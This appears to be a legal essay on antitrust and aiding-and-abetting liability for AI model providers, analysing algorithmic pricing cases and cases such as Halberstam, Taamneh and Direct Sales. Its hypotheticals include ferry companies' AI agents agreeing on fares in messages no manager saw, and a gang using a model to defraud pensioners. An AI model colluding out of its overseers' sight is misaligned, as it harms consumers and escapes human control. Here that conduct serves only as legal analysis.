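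The Court let enforcers presume that an agency had taken part if it knew about the message, unless the agency showed that it had objected, reported the matter to the authorities, or regularly given discounts above the cap. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough, because the agencies could not always tell who else had received the message.

The judges thus treated the technical cap and the message as different kinds of evidence. The cap explains why discounts converged, but an agency did not agree to anything if its software changed without its knowledge. American judges have reached much the same conclusion in cases about software that recommends prices.

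### One vendor, two casino cities

Cendyn sells hotels a program, originally developed by Rainmaker, that recommends room rates. A hotel continuously feeds it prices and occupancy figures. The program returns new rates at least once a day, and the hotel can choose to load them automatically. Guests in Las Vegas and in Atlantic City sued Cendyn and groups of casino-hotels for price-fixing. The trial judges dismissed both suits before the guests could obtain any documents from the defendants. Both groups of guests appealed, but only the Atlantic City group won.

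The Las Vegas guests originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the hotels agreed among themselves to use the program and follow its advice. They also alleged that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, raised prices. The guests abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with one another.

Only the licences then remained, and Judge Carlos Bea found that none of them restrained competition among hotels. Each required a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, and the hotel remained free to set its own rates and to buy other software. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose advice may increase a hotel's profits without making the adviser part of the business of renting rooms. Rival hotels could also hire the same market researchers, all learn that guests like a late check-out, and still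 have as much reason to compete as before.

The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges noted that their analysis might change if it had shared such data. They also left open the case of a firm that gives a third party binding power over its prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* criticised the ruling for exempting shared pricing software from the rule of reason, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. The ruling's footnotes make the exemption narrower than that, but the criticism has some force for vendors that keep each customer's data separate and still push every customer towards higher prices. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal in April 2026.

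Three months later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, revived the other suit, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The guests in this case had kept their hub-and-spoke claim and had alleged pooling. They said that the program processed each hotel's current, non-public data along with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it. They also alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that uniform adoption would bring much higher prices, and that one of its executives urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

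Judge Theodore McKee applied the usual test for circumstantial evidence. Competitors who behave alike may each be reacting sensibly to the same market, so a claimant must also point to what American lawyers call plus factors. Common ones are a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of an actual understanding, such as an exchange of confidential information. Years of financial trouble gave Atlantic City's hotels a motive. Between 2017 and 2019, the guests alleged, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

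The judge thought this especially odd in a casino town, where a guest in a cheap room may spend heavily at the tables, so a hotel acting alone would have cut its rates to fill its rooms. He wrote that he could think of no explanation other than collusion, which is too strong. General inflation accounts for part of the 2022 increase. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, opened only in 2018 and showed no clear trend in prices and mostly rising occupancy. The Ninth Circuit had also pointed out that economists expect firms to aim for profit instead of full rooms. At this stage, though, the guests needed only a plausible case, and the pooled data gave them one.

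Guests in both cities cited Cendyn's claim that hotels accept its recommendations 90 per cent of the time. The Ninth Circuit did not infer an agreement from this, since a hotel might trust the advice or like the convenience. The Third Circuit thought that it supported an inference of agreement, particularly as the Atlantic City guests alleged that staff needed special permission to override a rate and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. The Ninth Circuit, too, accepted that competitors who agree on a price have fixed it, even if some later depart from it. The hotels' final say over prices, which Cendyn's defenders had stressed, therefore does not rule out price fixing.

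### Whether the two rulings conflict

Law firms have described the Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling differently. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents it as a break from the Ninth Circuit, while *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says only that it may create a conflict. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* comes closest to what the judges decided, describing the ruling as the first by an appeals court on what claimants must plead in an algorithmic hub-and-spoke case.

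The two holdings are compatible because the Ninth Circuit ruled on licences without an agreement among competitors or pooled data, while the Third Circuit ruled on an alleged agreement that worked through pooled data. Under either holding, it would be unlawful for competitors to agree to follow a program's advice, but not merely to buy the same program. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) adds that the judges in the Atlantic City case did not decide how the software works or whether anyone broke the law.

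The Third and Ninth Circuits nevertheless differ in attitude. The New Jersey trial judge had dismissed the Atlantic City suit partly because it closely resembled the Las Vegas one. She also noted that the hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years, which hardly suggests a concerted plan. The Third Circuit replied that the guests were complaining about how the hotels used the program after 2017, not when they bought it, and that collusion might become possible only once enough rivals were contributing data. It also excused the guests from explaining how the algorithm worked, since they could not know that without access to Cendyn's files. A judge as confident as the Ninth Circuit in ordinary commercial explanations might have demanded more from the guests.

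The Third Circuit also addressed the International Center for Law & Economics' concern about whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas have formed a conspiracy. The court thought they had not, because each station uses its own copy separately. Judge McKee preferred a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether a man named Bob would be allowed to collect confidential price strategies from everyone in a market and then tell them all how to price. If Bob may not do this, an algorithm probably may not either.

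### Rental software

Disputes over rents have also centered on pooled data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants sued both the company and many large landlords. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw, in Tennessee, refused to dismiss the main claims. He gave most weight to the allegation that each landlord shared confidential data knowing that its competitors would do the same and that RealPage would use all of it. He nonetheless applied the rule of reason, partly because the landlords had not given up all control over their rents. In October 2025 more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed to pay over $141 million to settle with the tenants.

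Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, was harsher in a similar suit against Yardi, another supplier of rental software. In December 2024, in *Duffy v. Yardi*, he let the suit proceed under the per se rule, reasoning that the landlords had accepted an invitation much like the one in *Interstate Circuit*. But a California state court had ruled for Yardi that autumn in *Mach v. Yardi*, after examining evidence that the program did not use one client's confidential data to set another's rents. A claim that software pools clients' confidential data can therefore survive early dismissal and still fail once experts have examined the code.

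The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025, subject to approval by a federal judge. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The restriction on training matters to companies that build AI models because it addresses how confidential data can influence recommendations through a model's weights long after the data were entered.

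### California and New York

California amended its antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025 with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, including software, "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term.

AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy that already violates the Cartwright Act. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the price or term it recommends. Distribution includes selling, licensing or giving access to the algorithm, so both prohibitions apply directly to vendors. The second is new in substance, because a claimant who proves coercion doesn't have to prove a rim.

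The legislature did not define coercion. Requiring special permission to override a rate, or scoring customers on how often they override, might come close to coercion, while a recommendation that the customer can simply ignore does not. AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a case under the Cartwright Act, because a complaint must plausibly allege a conspiracy but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

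In the same month, New York passed a narrower law that covers only residential rents. It prohibits anyone from facilitating, knowingly or "with reckless disregard", an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software that performs a coordinating function. Such software collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data (which can include training an algorithm on it), and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords who set rents based on these recommendations can also be liable.

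This makes New York's law unusually direct about facilitators. A vendor can be liable for recklessness, a lower standard than knowledge, even if it did not intend the landlords to agree. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, before it took effect, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment and that New York had banned them even where they rest on public information. If courts accept that argument, it could also protect advice from other software, including much of what a language model produces.

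### A general model as a common pricing algorithm

Ten ferry companies that run their agents on one model clearly share software. Whether that model counts as a common pricing algorithm under California's AB 325 depends on whether it uses competitor data, which the statute does not limit to confidential information. If an agent looks up rivals' published fares before setting its own, the model arguably uses competitor data. On that reading, almost any capable model would qualify once two competitors used it to set prices.

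A provider can reasonably answer that its model is a general tool that two or more companies use, and that it takes in rivals' fares only because a ferry company told its agent to look them up. The methodology that uses competitor data is that company's own arrangement of instructions, tools and model, which no other company shares. This answer weakens if the provider, or a software firm building on its model, sells the ferry companies a ready-made fare-setting agent with the same instructions for all of them.

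Whether a general model meets the definition of a common pricing algorithm may matter less than it appears to, because AB 325 prohibits distributing one only as part of a conspiracy or with coercion. A provider that sells access on standard terms and has no interest in anyone's fares neither conspires nor coerces. The amendment therefore leaves the rim requirement roughly as the courts had set it, though claimants in California may find it easier to reach discovery.

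Training could connect customers who otherwise have no link to each other. If a provider trained new versions of its model on customers' traffic, one ferry company's unpublished fares might affect the advice that another received. Providers commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, which removes most of this risk. Without that promise, a claimant would still have to show that the companies knew about the training and relied on it, because a company unaware of the training would gain no assurance from it that a rival would keep its fares up.

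### Testing the ferry companies

In version A, people at the ferry companies have agreed on fares, so a court does not need to infer a rim. The companies are an ordinary cartel and are liable per se. The provider arranged nothing between them and did not know of their plan, so the fact that their agents run on its model does not make it a hub. A provider that had brought the companies together, or assured each of them that the others had signed, would be in Apple's position.

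Liability is less clear in Version B, because the agents settled on common fares in messages that no manager had seen. Under *Interstate Circuit*, competitors must have accepted an invitation knowing that joint action was intended, and the managers knew of neither the invitation nor the intention. The claimant would have to persuade a court to treat each agent's messages as its company's own. If the court did, the messages would prove the rim more directly than any of the 1934 evidence against the distributors.

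Even then, the rim would connect the ferry companies and would not include the provider. A claimant might compare the provider, whose model wrote both sides of the conversation, to the Toys "R" Us executive who carried one manufacturer's promise to the next. But that executive knew what the manufacturers had promised and wanted them to agree. The provider supplied the means of writing the messages, and nothing in version B suggests that anyone at the company had read them.

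In version C, the agents never communicate, but fares are still high. The passengers can show parallel conduct because all the companies charge similar fares. They can also show that ten companies bought access to the same model, but each purchase is a separate contract that leaves the company free to set its own fares, and the Las Vegas ruling treats such contracts as ordinary sales.

The passengers would then need plus factors. Ferry companies have a motive to keep fares up, but so do sellers in every market with few competitors, so the Third Circuit gives motive alone little weight there. Sailing half empty at a high fare looks like conduct against self-interest, especially if passengers spend money on board, but it may also reflect a sensible fear that a fare cut would start a price war. As plus factors, the Atlantic City guests pointed to pooled data and to Cendyn's assurances about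 what uniform adoption would achieve. The ferry passengers have nothing comparable, because each agent sees only its own company's data and the published fares, and the provider has made no proposal about fares to anyone.

Suppose a trade magazine then reports that ten of the twelve companies use the same model, so that every company knows about the others. The Ninth Circuit would not treat that knowledge as agreement. A manager might even guess that the model tends to recommend high fares to everyone, and worry less about undercutting as a result. But any seller in a small market makes predictions like this about its rivals, and each company can still cut its fares without breaking a promise. Without shared data, an invitation or an assurance, there is no "rim", meaning no agreement among the ten companies, and so the provider is not the hub of a conspiracy.

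In Version E, a plaintiff could again plausibly prove the rim, the agreement among the competing companies. The provider's fare-setting product pools their confidential data, as the Atlantic City guests said Cendyn's program did, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not rule on such facts. A company that knowingly lets its supplier use its unpublished fares and bookings to advise its rivals gives up an advantage, which makes little sense unless it expects their data in return. The Third Circuit listed this kind of disclosure among the acts that interdependence in a small market may not explain.

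The passengers would still have to show what each company knew. If the provider described the pooling in its sales material and told every company that its competitors would take part, their acceptance would closely resemble the distributors' response in *Interstate Circuit*. If the provider mentioned it only in a technical annex, some companies could say, as the travel agencies in Lithuania did, that they never learned of it. A company that regularly ignored the recommended fares would have another defence, since the Third Circuit accepted that a claim may fail where the alleged colluders routinely depart from the recommendations.

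The provider has fewer defences than its customers. It built the pooling, chose whom to sell it to and wrote the material that explains it, and after *Apple* it cannot avoid the per se rule by arguing that it runs no ferries. The Third Circuit said that software is unlawful if it facilitates a horizontal agreement, whether it is called a hub, an intermediary or a conduit. The provider could avoid the problem by giving each company advice drawn only from that company's data and public fares, or by using rivals' figures only once they were too old to reveal next weekend's prices.

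## Aiding and abetting

European cartel law and American conspiracy law apply to a helper that has in some way joined the wrongdoers' plan. Aiding and abetting requires no agreement, so it can apply to a firm that never joined the plan. But almost every crime uses ordinary goods and services, so a rule covering every supplier would be far too broad. American judges narrow the doctrine by considering what the helper knew and how much it helped.

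The standard statement of the civil rule is section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". For example, a man who passes stones to a friend who is throwing them at a bus is liable to the injured passengers, even if he throws none himself. The Restatement has legal force only where a court adopts it, but many state courts have adopted this section or something close to it.

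### The burglar's bookkeeper

*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) turned the section into a working test. Bernard Welch, who stole antiques and jewellery, killed Michael Halberstam in December 1980 while burgling Halberstam's house in Washington. Halberstam's widow sued both Welch and his partner, Linda Hamilton. According to Whittemore's *Halberstam v. Welch*, the couple's income had passed $1 million a year by 1978. Hamilton kept track of the stolen goods in their basement, did secretarial work, and accepted cheques that Welch's buyers made out to her. She was not present at the killing and did not know that Welch planned to burgle the house.

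The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the judgment against her. Judge Patricia Wald drew three elements from earlier cases, which Mentzer (2025), in *Reading Minds*, sets out:

- The person whom the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
- The defendant must be generally aware, while helping, of having a role in an overall illegal or tortious activity.
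- The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the main wrong.

The court weighed six factors to decide whether the help was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton's absence counted in her favour, but the other factors outweighed it. Her tasks would have been innocent in an honest antiques business, but here they helped Welch turn stolen goods into money. She performed them for five years while he grew rich without an outside job, and the judges inferred that she wanted the business to succeed.

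They also held her liable for the killing. Her knowledge that Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night was enough, because violence is a foreseeable risk of such crimes. Someone who knowingly assists one wrong can therefore owe damages for a more serious wrong that foreseeably follows from it.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

Congress gave the *Halberstam* test a much larger role in 2016, when it amended the Antiterrorism Act so that American victims of terrorism could sue those who help terrorists. The amendment covers anyone who aids and abets "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress named *Halberstam* as the proper legal framework for these claims, as the Justice Department noted in a brief to the Supreme Court. Successful claimants recover three times their losses.

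*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, in which a gunman trained by the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook (Knight Institute, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*). They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had removed too little of its material, and had recommended some of it to users. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

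The justices accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies were generally aware of its presence on their platforms. The dispute was over whether the companies had given knowing and substantial assistance. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* (Parr, 2024) describes the Court's approach as a sliding scale, on which strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker assistance, and greater assistance for weaker evidence of knowledge. For example, if a stranger drives a burglar away from a house with the alarm ringing, the help is so direct that a court can readily infer guilty participation. Selling the burglar his gloves helps him so little that a claimant would need powerful evidence of what the shopkeeper knew and wanted.

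The Court also rejected both the relatives' argument that helping ISIS was enough and the companies' argument that the help had to be strictly linked to the nightclub attack. A helper does not need to know every detail of the wrongdoer's plan, and remote support may be enough in some cases, but the help must relate to actual wrongs, not just to an organisation in general. The relatives had not alleged that the gunman ever used the platforms, or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack.

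Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, relied heavily on how ordinary the service was. ISIS could open accounts and post videos as anyone could, and the companies' relationship with it was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Thomas compared the companies to telephone companies, which do not become accomplices when dealers arrange drug sales by phone. He treated the recommendation algorithms as part of the same infrastructure because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. The complaint therefore rested on the companies' failure to remove ISIS, and the relatives had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering their crimes.

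The Court left open that a firm might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold unusually dangerous goods to a terrorist group, or deliberately promoted that group's content. A defendant's role in an illicit enterprise might also be so systemic that it aids everything the enterprise does, as Hamilton's arguably did. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurrence that the ruling was narrow and might not carry over to other contexts.

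The opinion is less clear about how much a helper must know or want. Mentzer finds three different tests in it: knowledge alone, a true purpose of making the wrong succeed, and an intent to make the wrong easier to commit. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether a bank would be liable if it knew that Osama bin Laden was using an account there for terrorism, and the government's lawyer said it would. Justice Samuel Alito then asked about a telephone company that had learned that a gangster was running his business on its line. The lawyer thought probably not, but said it depended. Both firms would be providing a routine service to a customer they knew was a criminal, as would a model provider that read a flagged conversation and left the account open.

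### Guns and unidentified dealers

Two years later the Court applied the same principles to manufacturers. Mexico sued seven American gun companies, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold weapons illegally to traffickers for the cartels. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most suits over the criminal use of their products, but not if they knowingly broke laws on gun sales, which can include aiding a dealer's illegal sale. The Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

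The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces most of Kagan's reasoning. She accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew this and could have done more to identify those dealers and cut them off. But Mexico had not named a dealer, a sale or a buyer, or explained how the manufacturers would know which dealers these were, since they sold to independent distributors and not to dealers directly. A claimant may accuse a defendant of aiding a whole category of crime without identifying particular instances, but must then show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Mexico undermined its case on this point by alleging that the manufacturers supplied honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms.

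Mexico also complained about the companies' designs, including guns with Spanish-language names and images from Mexican history. Kagan answered that these might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. A feature's appeal to criminals therefore proves little if law-abiding customers like it too. Model providers would make the same argument about fluent, persuasive prose.

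The result rests partly on the gunmakers' statutory protection, which Congress passed to stop suits like Mexico's. Jackson wrote separately that she was not deciding whether the same practices might amount to aiding and abetting under other statutes or the common law. But the broader principles come from the common law, and courts are likely to apply them to other products.

### Statutes that leave helpers out

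A claimant who can prove knowing and substantial help may still lose because the relevant statute does not allow suits against helpers. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a bank was the trustee for bonds that financed a property development. After doubts arose about the value of the land behind the bonds, the bank agreed to delay an independent review, and the issuer later defaulted. Buyers of the bonds sued the bank for aiding a securities fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 5–4, reasoning that the main securities fraud provision does not mention aiding and abetting and that Congress includes those words when it intends such liability.

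On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to much more serious allegations in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses, sued over a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, alleging that Cisco had promised to adapt it to the government's campaign against them, designed it to identify Falun Gong users by their internet activity, and kept improving it while Chinese officials tortured the people it helped them find. Cisco's alleged service was tailored to the wrongdoing, unlike the platforms' service in *Taamneh*.

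The claim failed anyway. Justice Amy Coney Barrett held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over certain wrongs against foreigners, so there could be no liability for aiding such wrongs. One claimant also relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett wrote that the Act's silence on aiding and abetting was enough to settle the issue. Jackson and Kagan agreed with that result but objected that the majority had read *Central Bank* to require "magic words", when the missing phrase was only one of several considerations in that case.

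After these rulings, private claimants in federal court need a statute that imposes liability for aiding. The Antiterrorism Act does so, and the Commodity Exchange Act allows some traders to sue those who wilfully help others break its rules. Congress also restored part of the liability that *Central Bank* had removed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, but not private investors, can pursue people who knowingly or recklessly assist a securities fraud.

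State common law differs because state judges developed the rule themselves and *Central Bank* interprets only federal statutes. Most states recognise claims for aiding fraud or a breach of fiduciary duty, and courts have also allowed claims for aiding assaults, thefts and, in Hamilton's case, a killing. There are exceptions, and the Texas Supreme Court has never decided whether Texas recognises the claim. Many states also require actual knowledge of the particular wrong. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that a bank's awareness of suspicious transactions was not enough. It added that even ordinary banking services can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows that they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. This treatment of ordinary services is more favourable to victims than *Taamneh*.

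### Criminal complicity

Federal prosecutors can charge aiding and abetting even when a criminal statute doesn't mention it, because section 2 of the federal criminal code lets them punish anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if that person had committed it. Section 2 covers wire fraud, which includes most fraud by phone or internet, and criminal price-fixing. The required mental state is harder to prove, and judges have struggled to define it since *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them. Judge Learned Hand held that Peoni had not aided the last buyer's crime, because an accomplice must take part in the venture as something he wishes to bring about, and Peoni did not care what happened to the notes after he sold them.

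*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) explained when knowledge can establish that intent. Justus Rosemond took part in a drug deal during which someone fired a gun, and prosecutors charged him with aiding the use of a firearm in a drug crime. The Supreme Court held that a person who actively participates in a crime with full knowledge of its circumstances intends to further it. Rosemond therefore had to have known about the gun while he still had a realistic chance to walk away. The Court expressly left open whether a shopkeeper has the required intent if he sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how it will be used. In a partial dissent, Justice Alito objected that the majority moved back and forth between knowledge and purpose as if they were the same.

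A model provider resembles the shopkeeper more than it resembles Rosemond. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, reads the law strictly and concludes that knowledge and indifference will generally not be enough for liability. It compares the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove incriminating words and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Two of its executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several warnings from officials, but prosecutors dropped their case four days into the trial.

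The guide identifies three differences: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. A jury could sensibly consider all three. But the FedEx case is a weak precedent because prosecutors never explained why they dropped it and no court ruled on the company's conduct. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. The guide also cites a Justice Department official's assurance in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. But the official was discussing digital assets, and prosecutors can change such a policy without a change in the law.

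A provider that helps customers remove its model's safeguards, or markets a version to people who want to deceive, would therefore resemble Backpage. One that receives warnings and keeps selling the same service to everyone would resemble FedEx. The second provider's legal position is uncertain, but its risk of conviction is currently low.

### The narrower English rule

Knowing assistance is not enough for liability in English tort law. A helper is liable if he procures the wrong, meaning that he induces someone to commit it, or if he joins a common design with the wrongdoer and does something to further it. The second ground resembles section 876(a) of the American Restatement, on acting in concert.

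The leading case on common design is *Fish and Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015). In 2010 conservation activists attacked the cages of a Maltese fish farm company in the Mediterranean and released its bluefin tuna. The company sued a British charity linked to the activists because the charity had sent out an appeal that raised £1,730 for the campaign. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a helper who shares the design can be liable for a fairly small contribution, but found by three votes to two that the charity's contribution was too trivial. Lord Toulson stressed that facilitating a wrong is not enough without the common design.

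*Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) then settled what a helper must know. The owners of the Beverly Hills Polo Club brand personally sued two directors of a clothing company that had infringed the brand's trade marks. A company can infringe a trade mark without knowing that it is doing anything wrong. But the Supreme Court held that a person who procures a wrong or joins in it must know the essential facts that make it wrongful, and nobody had established that the directors knew them.

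Under the English rule, the widow's claim against Hamilton would have depended on whether Hamilton shared Welch's design to burgle houses. Her years of bookkeeping might well have shown that she did. A model provider that knew about a fraud and did nothing would have a stronger defence in England than in California. English criminal law is broader than the civil rule, because under the Serious Crime Act 2007 a person can commit an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it.

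### The pensioners and their bank

The pensioners in the fraud case would probably sue under the common law of an American state. The gang's fraud satisfies the first element. The pensioners could easily connect the provider's service to their particular losses, because the gang's agents used the model to write the messages that persuaded them to move their savings. The relatives in *Taamneh* could not show such a connection.

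Several of the *Halberstam* factors favour the pensioners. The wrongful act is a planned fraud against vulnerable people. The model gives considerable help, since it finds targets and writes to them for two hundred agents at once. If the provider hosts the model, it is also present in a limited sense, because its computers produce each message during the fraud. But Hamilton could have seen what was in her basement, whereas the provider's staff have no comparable view of the millions of requests a server processes. If the provider had released the weights, it would not be present at all.

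The relationship between the parties favours the provider. The gang's accounts are all on standard terms, and the provider earns no more from fraud than from the same volume of honest work. That could change if the provider assigned a sales manager to the gang's largest account and offered it special terms while ignoring signs of the fraud.

The outcome is likely to depend on the provider's state of mind. Knowing that some customers commit fraud is not enough after *Smith & Wesson*, and there is no evidence of pervasive and culpable help if the provider treats the gang like any other customer. If its monitoring has flagged one account and nobody has reviewed it, the pensioners might argue wilful blindness, but they would need to show that staff avoided reviewing it because they suspected fraud. If an investigator has read the messages and understood the fraud, the provider has the specific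 knowledge that Mexico could not show.

How long the provider knowingly helped depends on what it did after that discovery. A provider that closes the account the next day has not knowingly assisted the fraud, even if the gang had been using the model for a year. If it leaves the account open for three months, it will argue that *Taamneh* imposes no duty to cut off a customer. The pensioners would answer that the provider actively helped by supplying new messages every day, and that *Casey* treats knowing service to a specific fraud as substantial help. The pensioners have the better argument under state fraud law, but the provider would still have a defence to claims from people who lost their money before it knew of the fraud.

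### Writing messages and carrying them

*Taamneh* suggests that the email company that delivered the gang's messages faces little risk of liability. A model also composes the messages, and in a fraud the words are the means of deception. An agent can even adapt its next reply when a pensioner becomes doubtful. A person who did this would play a larger role than Hamilton, who never spoke to a victim.

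The provider's best answer is that its staff trained a model to compose messages for anyone and made it available, but did not write the messages themselves. This resembles the platforms' decision to build algorithms that recommended any content to anyone. The Supreme Court also criticised the Ninth Circuit for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of on whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with it. If value to the wrongdoer were enough, the most useful general-purpose products would carry the greatest liability.

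These arguments make the model's contribution less important, but it still matters. Thomas emphasised that the platforms only transmitted other people's information, and he suggested that more direct, active and substantial help might require less proof of the defendant's state of mind. Writing the messages is more direct and active than carrying them, so on the sliding scale it should reduce how much knowledge the pensioners need to prove. A summary of the gang's activity in an investigator's inbox might therefore be enough against a model provider, though it would not be enough against an email company. The pensioners would still have to prove some knowledge, because the rule requires the provider to assist the fraud knowingly.

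Email companies and model providers also differ under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provides. Parr calls the statute a significant hurdle for claims against social media companies. An email company could rely on it for the gang's messages. A model provider would have more difficulty because its own system composed the text, although it could argue that the gang's instructions were the real source.

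### Ferry version D

In version D, the provider's record of the flagged messages identifies the companies and probably the routes, so the provider cannot argue, as the gunmakers did, that the wrongdoers are unidentified and two levels down the supply chain. If a software firm had built the agents and held the accounts, the provider might know only that firm's name, and its position would be closer to the gunmakers'.

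As under Article 101, the passengers would struggle to identify a wrong that the provider helped commit. Unless a court treats the agents' messages as an agreement between their companies, a claim for aiding fails at the first element, however much the provider knew. Passengers in versions B and C face the same problem.

If a court does attribute the messages to the companies, the passengers could sue the companies for price-fixing under federal law. *Central Bank* and *Cisco* would probably prevent them from suing the provider for aiding the price-fixing, because the Sherman Act does not mention aiding and abetting. They would have to prove that the provider had joined the conspiracy, which is harder, or find a state law that covers aiding and abetting. Prosecutors could charge the provider with aiding the crime under section 2 of the federal criminal code, but they would need to show that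 it intended the collusion to succeed, and an unanswered alert is poor evidence of intent.

The passengers' evidence would be much stronger if the provider's staff had responded to the alert by helping, for example by reconnecting the agents' message channel after a filter blocked it, or by advising a ferry company on wording that the filter would not catch. Those acts would resemble the coaching at Backpage, and the provider could no longer describe its conduct as a failure to intervene.

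## Selling a general-purpose product that some buyers misuse

Few providers will teach a customer to evade a filter, but most sell the same service to anyone who pays, knowing that some buyers will misuse it. The two leading American cases on when such a sale makes the seller an accomplice date from the 1940s. One concerns sugar for illegal distillers, and the other concerns morphine for a country doctor.

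### Sugar and morphine

About twenty-two illegal stills operated within fifty miles of Utica, New York, in 1937 and 1938. Joseph Falcone, a local sugar dealer, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags in just over six months of 1937 and resold them to three wholesale grocers, who supplied the distillers. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), his trade was far larger while the stills were running than before or after. Other defendants in the case sold yeast and five-gallon cans.

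Judge Learned Hand assumed that all these sellers knew where their goods ended up, but still reversed their conspiracy convictions. In his view, someone who sells innocent goods does not join a crime merely by continuing a lawful trade after learning what the buyer does with them. Several other appeals courts had upheld convictions based on that knowledge alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on narrower grounds in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Prosecutors had accused the sellers of joining a conspiracy among the distillers, but the evidence did not show that the sellers knew of any conspiracy. The justices noted that prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding the illegal distilling itself.

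Three years later Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, relied on *Falcone* and lost. It had sold morphine tablets to Dr John Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and resold them to addicts and dealers. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940 Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, and by late 1939 he was receiving enough for 400 average doses a day.

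In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate, a doctor who bought its morphine. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales in 1936 that convicted doctors were buying from it. More than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics to doctors, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 convicted doctors were Direct Sales customers. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 but kept offering large discounts on lots of 500 and 1,000. When Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, it sent him 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 separately. It enclosed a sticker suggesting that he anticipate future needs and use the discounts.

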